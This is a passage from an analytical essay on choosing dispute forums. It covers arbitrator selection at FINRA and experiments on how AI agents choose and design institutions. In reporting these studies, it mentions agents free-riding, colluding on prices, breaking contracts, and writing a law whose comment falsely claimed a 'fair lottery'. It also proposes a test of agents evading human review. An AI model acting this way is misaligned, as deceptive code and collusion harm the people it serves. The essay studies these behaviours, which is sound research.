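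In the 536 cases with full lists of names, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were roughly 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. If firms and investors were equally good at striking names, an arbitrator's leaning should make no difference to the chance of being chosen.

Everyone on a list is competing for the same case, so differences between cases can't easily explain who gets picked from it. This counts against the objection that some arbitrators only look friendly to the industry because they get the weak cases. The 2007 rule change also counts against it. Before then, each side could strike as many names as it liked. After FINRA limited strikes to four, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

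Knowledge of the arbitrators seems to make the difference. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private "strike lists" of arbitrators to avoid. Investors who hired lawyers specialising in securities arbitration got arbitrators whose usual awards were about 8 points higher than those of arbitrators who heard cases from investors without a lawyer. Investors who hire specialists may differ in other ways, so the lawyers may not explain the whole gap.

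### Why competition among arbitrators can backfire

The analysis so far assumes that arbitrators don't change their awards to get work. But in the list of ten, the arbitrator who would award 70% is never chosen if only the firm is informed. She can get work by lowering her award to 55%, which moves the colleague at 60% into the group that the firm strikes. He then has a reason to lower his award too. If arbitrators cared only about fees, they would all end up awarding as little as they could.

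When both sides are informed, the same ambition pulls arbitrators towards the middle, because the one at 10% never gets any work either. Egan and colleagues cite older research on disputes between unions and employers, who both know the arbitrators well, which found that the arbitrators were close to interchangeable. That is a good sign when both sides are informed, but interchangeable arbitrators aren't necessarily fair, because they would also rule alike if they had all competed to please one side.

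Most arbitrators presumably care about fairness as well as money. In the model that Egan and colleagues built, an arbitrator who thinks the fair award is *b* and actually awards *a* has an expected payoff of

chance of being chosen × (fee − *θ*|*a* − *b*|),

where *θ* is the cost to her of departing from what she thinks is fair. They estimated *θ* from the way awards rose after the 2007 change. It implies that an arbitrator will move one percentage point away from her idea of a fair award for about $100.

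Suppose an arbitrator thinks 65% is fair and earns $1,200 if she is chosen. With made-up chances of being chosen, 65% gives her a 5% chance at the full fee, worth $60 on average. At 60% her chance rises to 11%, but her discomfort at departing from what she thinks is fair takes $500 off the value of the case, so the option is worth $77. At 55% her chance is 16% and the discomfort takes off $1,000, which leaves $32. She therefore chooses 60%. If the fee doubles to $2,400, the three options are worth $120, $209 and $224, and she moves down to 55%. The higher fee makes her less fair by her own standard, because she receives it only if the firm doesn't strike her.

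The table gives the model's estimates for changes to the real system, where the average award is 53% of the claim.

| Change | Effect on the average award |
|---|---|
| Neither side has any say in who is appointed | Up 8 points |
| Both sides are fully informed | Up about 7 points |
| Double the arbitrators' pay | Down 6 points |
| Cut their pay by a quarter | Up about 1 point |
| Six strikes each instead of four | Down 6 points |
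| Fifteen names on the list instead of ten | Up 3.7 points |
| Fifteen names and six strikes | Down 0.7 points |

FINRA adopted the last of these for its lists of public arbitrators in 2017. Regulators and others had suggested more strikes and higher pay to help investors, and both would help if investors knew as much as firms do.

The 8 points in the top row are worth about $60,000 in an average case. Firms gain about 60% of that by striking the right names and the other 40% because the whole pool has shifted in their favour. A single well-informed investor can strike as skilfully as the firm, but she is still choosing from a pool of arbitrators who have learned to please firms. She would also help the next investor a little, since every informed striker gives arbitrators a reason to be less harsh.

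These estimates are less solid than the evidence on who gets chosen. The model assumes that investors strike arbitrators at random, although those with specialist lawyers clearly do better than chance. It also compares awards with what arbitrators would have awarded if nobody were choosing them, which may be more or less than the investors deserved. The finding that firms pick better from the same list doesn't depend on the random-striking assumption or on this benchmark.

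### The National Arbitration Forum

FINRA at least gives every brokerage customer the same forum. In most other consumer contracts, the company also chooses the organisation that runs the arbitration, so a customer who can strike arbitrators from a list may be using a list drawn up by the company's chosen provider.

On 14 July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the National Arbitration Forum, then the largest American arbitrator of overdue credit-card debts. She alleged fraud and challenged the company's ties to the lending and debt-collection industries, according to a summary of the complaint by Kloppenburg, a judge in a later case. Swanson said the company presented itself as neutral while a hedge fund that part-owned it linked it to Axiant, a large debt-collection agency, according to ABA Journal's *An AG's Quick Victory*.

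The case ended within a week. Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009) reports that the company denied the allegations but agreed to stop handling any consumer or employment arbitrations from 24 July. It kept its domain-name work. MPR News' *Class-action suit filed against consumer arbitration group* (2009) adds that the company admitted no wrongdoing, and that three people soon filed class actions against it.

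Minnesota's case therefore ended before any court could decide whether the ties were as Swanson described them or, more importantly, whether they changed any ruling. Public Justice, a campaigning law firm that had spoken to hundreds of consumers and their lawyers, told Congress that month about repeated reports of abuses throughout the company's system. But people who contact such a firm aren't a random sample of debtors. The case is good evidence that a regulator can close a forum quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of bias than the FINRA data.

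The allegations, if true, also describe a different problem from the one Egan and colleagues measured. An arbitrator who wants repeat business leaves a record of rulings that an outsider can analyse. A provider that shares an owner with one of the parties may leave no such evidence in any single case, and a debtor would have had to look up which other companies the hedge fund owned. An AI agent could do that in a minute, but only where ownership records are public.

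### What firms choose when both sides have lawyers

When large companies contract with each other, the choice is much closer to a joint one. Both have lawyers, and both expect to be plaintiff in some disputes and defendant in others. *The Flight to New York* (Eisenberg and Miller, 2009) examines 2,882 contracts that public companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002. The filing rules covered only important contracts, so the parties had probably negotiated them carefully.

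New York law governed 46% of the contracts and Delaware law 15%. Forum clauses were much rarer, with only 39% of the contracts naming a court. Of those, 41% named New York courts and 11% Delaware courts. New York's courts were therefore named in only about 16% of all the contracts, although the 46% figure is sometimes taken as a measure of their popularity.

Miller and Eisenberg (2009) argue in *The Market for Contracts* that New York works to attract this business and that there is a robust market for law and forums. This is the best real-world support for the idea that forums compete on quality when informed parties choose together.

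The same firms make different choices when the other side has no lawyer. Eisenberg, Miller and Sherwin (2008), in *Arbitration's Summer Soldiers*, compared 26 consumer contracts with 164 other contracts from large companies. More than three-quarters of the consumer contracts required arbitration, but fewer than 10% of the important contracts that weren't with consumers or employees did. If arbitration were simply fairer and cheaper, one would expect the companies to choose it in those contracts too. Eisenberg and colleagues suspect that companies put the clauses in consumer contracts to prevent class actions.

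That is plausible, but there is also an innocent explanation. A court case may be worth its cost in a dispute over a $50 million merger but not in one over a phone bill, so a company could honestly prefer courts for the first and arbitration for the second. The consumer sample is also small. Still, the comparison does show that a clause in a company's consumer terms is a poor guide to the forum it would accept when negotiating with an equal.

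### Habit and numbers

Informed parties might also choose the same forum for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Sanga (2014), in *Choice of Law*, analysed nearly a million contracts from 1996 to 2012 and found firms converging on the laws of Delaware, New York and Nevada. His evidence, which he calls suggestive, points to network effects in New York's case. The more contracts use a state's law, the more rulings explain it and the more lawyers know it, which makes it safer for the next contract. For Delaware and Nevada, he thinks firms' choice of where to incorporate locks them in.

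Habit may matter even more. *The (W)hole Story* (Nyarko 2019) used software to read about half a million contracts from 2000 to 2016 and found that only about half named any forum. The final contract had a forum clause 90% of the time when the first draft included one, and 16% of the time when it didn't. *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts* (Nyarko 2021) reports no evidence that the lawyers bargained over whether to include a clause, or that their firms updated the templates as circumstances changed.

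Nyarko also asked lawyers about the missing clauses. They called leaving one out "negligent" and "borderline malpractice", but some had done it themselves. They may have been careless, or the clause may not have been worth an hour of negotiation, despite what they said. Either way, it is risky to treat a clause in a contract between two sophisticated firms as proof that they weighed the options and picked the best forum.

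A finding by Adam Badawi and Elisabeth de Fontenay may explain some of this. In merger agreements, lawyers bargain hard over terms that are easy to price, such as the fee for walking away from the deal, and the first draft has little influence on how those terms end up. Terms that are hard to price mostly stay as drafted. Few lawyers could say how much it is worth to sue in New York instead of Delaware. An AI agent that could estimate the value at, say, $40,000 would give its principal a figure to bargain with. But agents that write contracts from standard templates could just as easily copy the old clause into huge numbers of new contracts.

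### What arbitration specialists say they want

Surveys record the preferences people state, rather than the contract terms they sign. The *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), by White & Case and Queen Mary University of London, drew on 2,402 questionnaires and interviews with 117 people. Respondents could name up to five preferred seats. The seat is the legal home of an arbitration, and its courts supervise the arbitration and can annul the award. London led with 34%, followed by Singapore and Hong Kong with 31% each, Beijing with 20% and Paris with 19%.

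Interviewees explained their preferences by citing local courts that support arbitration, a neutral and impartial legal system, and a good record of enforcing awards. These are roughly the reasons the competition argument predicts. But as the researchers point out, these are stated preferences rather than counts of cases. The respondents also weren't mainly customers. About two-thirds were private lawyers, arbitrators or both, and only 10% were in-house lawyers for companies or governments, who are closer to the people paying the bill.

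Far fewer contracts require arbitration than the survey would suggest. In the survey, 87% of respondents preferred arbitration for cross-border disputes, alone or alongside methods such as mediation. *The Flight From Arbitration* (Eisenberg and Miller, 2007) found that about 11% of 2,858 contracts from 2002 required arbitration, and only 20% of the international ones did. The two groups differ in almost every respect, including the year, the country and the kind of contract, so neither figure refutes the other. Still, the contracts companies sign are better evidence of what they do than what arbitration specialists recommend.

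One answer in the survey does suggest that habit isn't the only reason users choose a seat. Asked how sanctions had affected their cases, 30% of respondents said they had chosen a different seat, so experienced users apparently will move when their usual seat becomes a problem.

Other answers give less reason to think that the parties' choices protect outsiders. Some interviewees had doubts about Paris and mentioned its courts' controversial decisions to annul awards in cases with corruption allegations. Two companies may both want courts that leave awards alone, even when closer review would benefit the public. Most respondents (61%) also opposed publishing awards in ordinary commercial cases, even with the sensitive parts removed.

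### What would change if an AI did the striking

An investor in a FINRA arbitration already receives a report on each arbitrator on her list, including the case numbers of past cases, and the awards are public. Egan and colleagues say in a footnote that a consumer could in principle use this information to repeat their analysis, but they doubt that anyone would. An AI agent could do it in an afternoon at most. Some lawyers have begun to do something similar. One told the survey's interviewers about an AI tool that searches arbitrators' résumés and makes listing candidates much quicker.

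If many investors had such help, the pool of arbitrators could improve, as well as the choices made from it. In the list of ten, when no investor is informed, each of the six harshest arbitrators has a one-in-six chance of being chosen, and the four most generous have none. If one investor in ten has an AI agent that knows every arbitrator's record, the chance falls to 15% for each of the four harshest and rises to 20% for each of the two in the middle. This would give arbitrators a reason to move towards the middle, but a weak one at first, because an arbitrator can't know who else will be on a list and still has to avoid being among the four most generous.

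The agent has too little data to compare arbitrators reliably. In an average case, the arbitrator has decided only about four consumer disputes before. Awards have a standard deviation of 60 percentage points, so an average of four is typically off by about 30 points, about twice the 14-point difference the agent is trying to detect. Adjusting for the type of case would help somewhat, but an agent that presented the result as a confident ranking would still mislead its principal. A brokerage firm may also remember how an arbitrator behaved in hearings and in cases that settled, which the published awards don't show. In most commercial arbitration, even the awards are secret, so an outsider's agent has nothing to analyse.

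AI could therefore widen the gap, particularly if the firm also has the stronger model, which is an advantage in the trading experiments described in the next section. In the survey, 19% of respondents thought AI would make it easier in the coming years for newcomers to compete with better-resourced rivals, and 13% thought it would make it harder. An investor might also ask the assistant in her own broker's app which arbitrators to strike, and that assistant would have a conflict of interest.

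Arbitrators would adapt as well. An arbitrator who knew that investors' agents ranked arbitrators by the average share of the claim they awarded could be generous with $10,000 claims and strict with $1 million ones. The agents would rate her as balanced, but the firms, which care about the total they pay, would know that she favored them.

A randomised trial could settle much of this. FINRA could offer half of the investors without a specialist lawyer an AI-made ranking of the arbitrators on their lists, then compare the two groups. If informed striking is worth 4.5 points, as the model implies, a trial that compared only awards would need about 2,800 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which is more than Egan and colleagues found in two decades. But the leanings of the chosen arbitrators vary far less than awards do. If researchers estimated those leanings from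 earlier cases, around 150 cases per group might be enough to show whether the AI had changed who got picked.

That trial would miss the effect on the pool, because arbitrators who face both groups can't rule differently for each before they know who will be striking names from the list. To measure that effect, FINRA would have to offer the rankings to every investor in some cities and none in others. Its lists already depend on where the hearing takes place, so researchers could check whether the same arbitrators began to award more in the cities where investors had the rankings.

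## Which institutions do AI agents choose in experiments?

Experiments are the best way to find out how an AI agent would choose an arbitrator after reading every arbitrator's record. The first relevant experiment copied a 2006 study of people by the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. They tested whether people would join a sanctioning institution, a group whose members can reward or punish one another, when they could just as easily join a group without sanctions.

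Their 84 participants played in sets of twelve for 30 rounds. In each round, every player picked one of the two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the group's shared project. The experimenters multiplied the project's tokens by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members, including those who had contributed nothing. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the member punished.

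In the first round, 37% of participants chose the sanctioning group, and they earned less than the others (39 tokens against 44). By the last round, 93% were in the sanctioning group, where they contributed an average of 19 of their 20 tokens and earned 51. The few people left in the other group contributed 3 and earned 42.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The share who ended up in the sanctioning group ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich and averaged 85%. The results from five laboratories passed every test the researchers had set in advance, but in Oxford and Warsaw, members of the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more than the others. People seem to move to the sanctioning group when they see that its members earn more,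 though less unanimously than the original study suggested.

### The same choice for AI agents

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave this choice to simulated AI agents. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. They could see what everyone had done, without names, but could not talk, and their instructions set no goal. If an agent contributes *c* tokens and the *n* members of its group contribute *C* in total, the agent's payoff before any sanctions is

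20 − *c* + 1.6*C*/*n*.

When all seven agents join one group and contribute everything, each ends up with 1.6 × 140/7 = 32 tokens plus the second 20, or 52 in total. When nobody contributes, each ends up with 40. But an agent that keeps its tokens while the other six contribute everything ends up with 20 + 1.6 × 120/7 + 20 = 67.4, which is 15.4 more than it would get by contributing. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, which more than cancels the gain. But each of the six would keep one more token by leaving the punishment to the others.

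| Players | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, 2006 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100.0% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
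| o1-preview (one run) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models were early "reasoning" models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning led models to free-ride. The o1-mini agents fit that conclusion well, since they mostly avoided sanctions and their contributions eventually fell to zero.

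The o3-mini agents at medium effort are harder to explain. They chose the sanctioning group every time, which could have supported cooperation, but contributed only about half their tokens. They earned 41.5 tokens a round, less than the 43.7 earned by the low-effort version, which chose it less than half the time.

The most cooperative agents hardly punished anyone. They preferred rewards, which only move tokens between members and so add nothing to the group's total. The threat of punishment may still have kept them contributing, or they might have contributed without it. This experiment can't show which, because those agents were almost never in the group without sanctions.

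The human figure in the table also covers only the final rounds, after people had learned which group paid better, while the agents' figures cover all 15 rounds. The results are dated, since the models are from 2024 and early 2025. For two of the models, the researchers could afford only one run. A sanctioning group also isn't much like a forum, since its members punish whomever they like without a complaint or a ruling.

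### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, came closer to contracting institutions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, and told each to maximise its own points. The simulated agents faced four dilemmas in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to cheat:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.
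- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a shared pot.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who can keep the proceeds.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the lower one wins a bonus at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

The researchers then added different arrangements to each dilemma. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, partners changed, but each agent could see its new partner's recent record. Under mediation, agents could let a neutral program move for them. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each did.

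Each score below is an average across the four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
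| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract can resolve the prisoner's dilemma with one clause. Suppose that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve much the same by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it, and defecting for a player who delegates alone.

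Tewolde and colleagues also proved that, with contracts or mediation, players can get the payoffs of any outcome they would all prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. They can do so in a new equilibrium whose threats they would have reason to carry out. The same holds for repetition and for the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough. In the proof, players follow the better plan until somebody departs from it, then go back to the old equilibrium.

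In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an 80% chance of another round means five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate expect 10 points each. A player who defects at once gets 3 points, then 1 in each remaining round, of which there are four on average, for an expected total of 7.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, because it is also an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. The scores therefore measure how well these models found the cooperative equilibrium. They found it more often with contracts than with reputation, and giving them more reputation data slightly lowered their scores. The judge in the Champagne model told merchants only whether someone had an unpaid award, which might suit AI agents better than a long history.

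To simulate selection, the researchers began with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps in which models that earned more than average became more common. Without any arrangement, the most cooperative agents died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation became almost universal, because the agents that handled agreements badly disappeared. This is some evidence that competition among agents need not weaken institutions. However, the scores count only the players' own points, so the furniture makers' agents, which agreed to cap the price of plywood, would also score well. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation of this kind can be collusion.

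The researchers, not the agents, decided whether a game would have contracts, mediation or neither. In games with contracts, each agent drafted a contract, and in games with mediation, each drafted a mediator. The agents then voted on the drafts, and each could decline the winner. So the experiment doesn't show that agents would prefer contracts if they were offered both.

Most importantly, enforcement in these experiments was free and certain, whereas real forums charge fees and sometimes fail to enforce. If the 2-point payment in the contract above goes through with probability *q*, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 2 points from cooperating only if *q* is above one half. Cooperation also gives each player just 1 extra point, so an enforcement fee of more than 1 point each would make the contract pointless.

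### When enforcement has a price

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market whose institutions included a court that charged a fee. Their 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They traded by barter, and an agent could take its partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51 of 200, the researchers added programs that always cheated.

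In one version of the market, a victim could file a complaint for a fee of 1 point. If the court found the other trader guilty, it fined that trader 5 points and gave the victim 3. If the complaint failed, the filer lost another 2. Filing gained points on average if the chance of winning was above 60%, and a genuine victim should have won nearly every time, because the court checked complaints against a public record of trades. Yet the agents rarely filed complaints. Ng and Shen think the fee and the fine for failed complaints discouraged them.

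Honest agents earned a total of 852 points in the market with the court, compared with 1,209 in a market where agents could only talk and 1,556 in one with a free mediator. They earned the least, 685, in the market with costly punishment. With contracts, which ranked first in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, they earned 1,130, less than with talk alone. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They also broke about 21% of the contracts that came due.

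Ng and Shen's experiment is the nearest thing to a comparison of forums for AI agents, but it has serious weaknesses. They ran each version once, with one model, and assigned the institutions instead of letting agents choose. The fee can't easily explain the court's poor result. If few agents filed, few paid the fee, and the market with the court was already well behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived. The extra rules may have made agents warier of trading, or the gap may be partly chance. Since the mediator was free and the court wasn't, the comparison also can't separate the effect of the type of institution from the effect of its price.

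Punishment has also done badly in other simulations. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), four agents contributed to a shared pot for ten rounds, with or without the option of paying to punish one another. When people play this game, punishment raises final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among agents running on six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. At three of the sizes, agents tended to punish higher contributors. The largest model's agents did punish low contributors, but contributions still didn't rise.

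All six models are old and belong to one family, and the software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a punishment decision. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a case in which an AI model's punishments did raise later contributions, which stayed higher after the punishing stopped. So punishment can work among AI agents, but its success among people isn't enough reason to assume that it will.

The instructions may matter as much as the institution. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), agents told to maximise their final earnings contributed almost nothing, even though they could punish one another. In the two experiments described earlier, GPT-4o agents never free-rode when they had no stated goal and 15 rounds to play. They free-rode about 80% of the time when Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximise their own points in a single round. The number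 of rounds could explain some of that difference, but a principal who tells an agent only to get the best price is giving it an instruction close to the one Tewolde and colleagues used.

### How agents shop

A deal usually determines the forum for disputes, so how agents choose deals matters too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents searched for restaurants and building contractors, talked to the businesses' agents and placed orders. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying fast as from offering better quality.

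Agents' tendency to take the first acceptable offer is a problem for the argument that sellers with bad forums will lose business. An agent that does this also accepts the offer's forum clause, and never finds out that the second seller had a better one. A seller could therefore keep a dispute panel that favors it and win business by answering quickly. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing, but any test of forum choice has to allow for the order in which agents see the options.

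Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and for how much. Their agents then bargained with no human involvement until the trades were complete. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Using prices from all four versions, it estimated that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant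 effect on prices.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and those with the stronger agent rated theirs 4.05. Of 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance would often produce. The participants were volunteers from one company, which sells both models and would benefit if customers paid more for the stronger one. Still, if people can't tell that an agent sold their bike for $27 too little, they are unlikely to notice a clause that sends disputes to an unfavorable forum.

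### A test of forum choice

There seems to be no published experiment in which AI agents choose among dispute forums. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) covers simulated courtrooms and systems that predict judgments, where the designers pick the forum. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a program that simulates a single mediation procedure, also chosen by its designers.

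A direct test could use the $400 database job, which costs the seller $300 and is worth $500 to the buyer. Before the work starts, an agent reads descriptions of two forums and picks one. Each forum charges $0.50, $5 or $50 and takes either an hour or ten days to rule, and each day of waiting costs the winner $2. Either a person reads the file or only software does. The forum is also neutral, seller-friendly or buyer-friendly. These features make 36 possible forums, and researchers could show agents random pairs to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

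The table gives sample error rates for the three kinds of forum and shows how they affect the two sides before fees. As before, *d* is the chance of a refund when the seller did nothing, and *e* is the chance of a refund when the seller did honest work, but here the buyer disputes every job.

| Forum | *d* | *e* | Seller earns by performing | Seller earns by cheating | Buyer's result if the seller does what pays best |
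|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.05 | $80 | $40 | $120 |
| Seller-friendly | 0.10 | 0 | $100 | $360 | −$360 |
| Buyer-friendly | 0.95 | 0.40 | −$60 | $20 | −$20 |

The researchers would randomly assign the choice of forum to the seller's agent, the buyer's agent, both together, or a computer that picks at random. The computer's picks would show how each forum affects the seller's honesty when no agent has selected it. A seller's agent choosing alone has an obvious reason to pick the seller-friendly forum. A buyer's agent's choice reveals more, because its best option depends on when it chooses. At signing, it should pick the neutral forum, because a seller who expects to lose the payment even for honest work won't do any. After delivery, it should pick the buyer-friendly forum. A buyer's agent that picks the buyer-friendly forum at signing is just looking for a favorable judge,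 and its choice costs the buyer $140.

To tell drift from evasion, the researchers would include some pairs of forums that differ only in whether they have human review, and would vary the price of that review. In half of these trials, the agent would learn that the database contains stolen addresses, which a human reviewer would report. Agents would be drifting if they gave up human review when its price rose, and did so equally often for clean and stolen data. They would be evading review if they avoided it more often when the data was stolen, even at the same price. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share choosing human review would take about 390 choices with each kind of data.

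The researchers would need to collect those choices from several models and under several wordings, because a label alone can change what agents do. When Teo changed only the label on the punishments in his game, agents running on one model contributed 10.7 tokens when he called them "punishment" but 5.9 when he called them "points". The researchers should also vary which forum comes first, and compare agents told to maximise earnings with agents told to act as their principal would want.

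Experiments should also vary what agents know about the forums. Some agents would get only the forum's own advertising, some its error rates in plain language, and some a sample of 40 past rulings. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) found that similar information had a large effect in a simulation of Manhattan. AI agents acting for drivers declined about 80% of a ride-hailing platform's offers to move to another area, but only about 25% when they could read the platform's rules in plain language. If error rates changed the choice of forum as much, that would be a good argument for making forums publish them.

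Enforcement should also fail in some trials. The buyer could pay in advance without escrow, and one refund in ten would never arrive. The neutral forum would still keep the seller honest, but only just, since 0.9 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.765 and the threshold is 0.75. Agents that understood this would avoid slightly less accurate forums.

Simulated agents might still choose differently when real money is at stake, so the last stage would be a market like Anthropic's with forum clauses added. A market of that size would produce about 186 choices of forum, enough to detect a strong preference. But if one deal in 20 led to a dispute, there would be only about nine rulings, far too few to compare how well the forums judged.

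## Can AI agents write rules that work?

An AI agent that dislikes every available forum could try to design its own, and a few researchers have let simulated agents write rules. In Ng and Shen's market, the agents drafted designs for the free mediator that did so well and voted on them, as agents also did in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues. But they had to build these designs from a short list of actions, such as carrying out the trade as offered or splitting the difference. In a newer experiment, agents could write almost any rule they could program.

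### Five agents and a lake

The newer experiment builds on GovSim, a simulated commons that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one version, AI agents share a lake and decide each month how many tons of fish to catch. If they catch too much, the fish die out. The agents can discuss how much to catch, but they can't pass binding rules.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added a legislature and called the result GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents running on the same model fish for up to 12 rounds. After each harvest the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity:

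next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch)).

If the agents take 50 fish from a full lake of 100, the other 50 double and refill it. If they take 60, the next round starts with 80. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, so the five need 35. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and one whose savings run out is permanently removed.

After the harvest, the agents talk, and each can propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move fish between agents' accounts and a shared treasury, or remove agents from the lake. Software first tests the law on a copy of the lake, and the agent that proposed it gets two chances to fix any errors. The voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

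Rehm compared agents that could make laws with agents that could only talk, at three levels of scarcity. He ran each combination 40 times, five times with each of eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Qwen and Mistral. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Capacity of the lake | Fish available per round in the long run | Success with talk only | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
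| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

With plenty of fish, laws raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 30 out of 40. If laws made no difference, a gap that large would be fairly unlikely (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance, and correcting for this raised the p-value to .211. The effect varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one.

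Even if the gain is real, it shows only that the agents' laws were better than none. Like the planned AgentCity experiment, this one has no comparison group with laws written by a person. When fish are plentiful, one line of code limiting each agent to 10 fish would keep the lake full forever. That limit wouldn't save agents that catch too little. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, and they seem to have starved because they caught too little.

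### Why the agents voted down the laws they needed

When the lake's capacity falls to 56, it yields 28 fish a round, exactly enough to feed four agents. Laws alone made little difference at that capacity, but two changes each raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 11 out of 40.

One change was extended reasoning, and all eleven groups that succeeded with it removed members. The other was a treasury that started with 100 fish. The agents still had to pass laws to share out the fish, but ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members. For contracts, the nearest equivalent might be an insurance fund that covers losses from failed deals, so the two sides don't have to fight over who takes the loss. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, six groups succeeded, too few to rule out chance.

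The agents often recognized what they had to do but rarely voted for it. Across all three levels of scarcity, about 17% of the laws they proposed would have removed an agent named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of catch limits. At the most severe level of scarcity, agents voted for a removal law 6% of the time when it would remove them, and only 18% of the time when it would spare them.

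Only one law that named several agents for removal passed at that level. It removed four of the group's five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. That group was the only one of the 40 to finish without starvation, so it counts as a success by Rehm's measure even though it exiled most of its members.

A comment in that law's code described a "fair lottery", but the code had no lottery and sorted agents by how long they had been in the game. Since they had all started together, it seems to have kept whoever came first on the list. The voters saw a summary instead of the code. An AI agent that reads only the summary of a dispute clause in a seller's Legal Context Protocol file runs a similar risk.

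### The same law, now or later

Laws that would remove somebody only in a future crisis passed more often. To find out why, Rehm asked agents to vote on altered copies of one law from a game. Once the stock fell to a set level, the law limited catches and removed any agent that could not meet its needs. In one copy, the level was just above the current stock, so the dry run removed an agent and the ballot named that agent. In another, the level was 10 fish, far below the current stock, so the dry run changed nothing and the ballot listed no effects.

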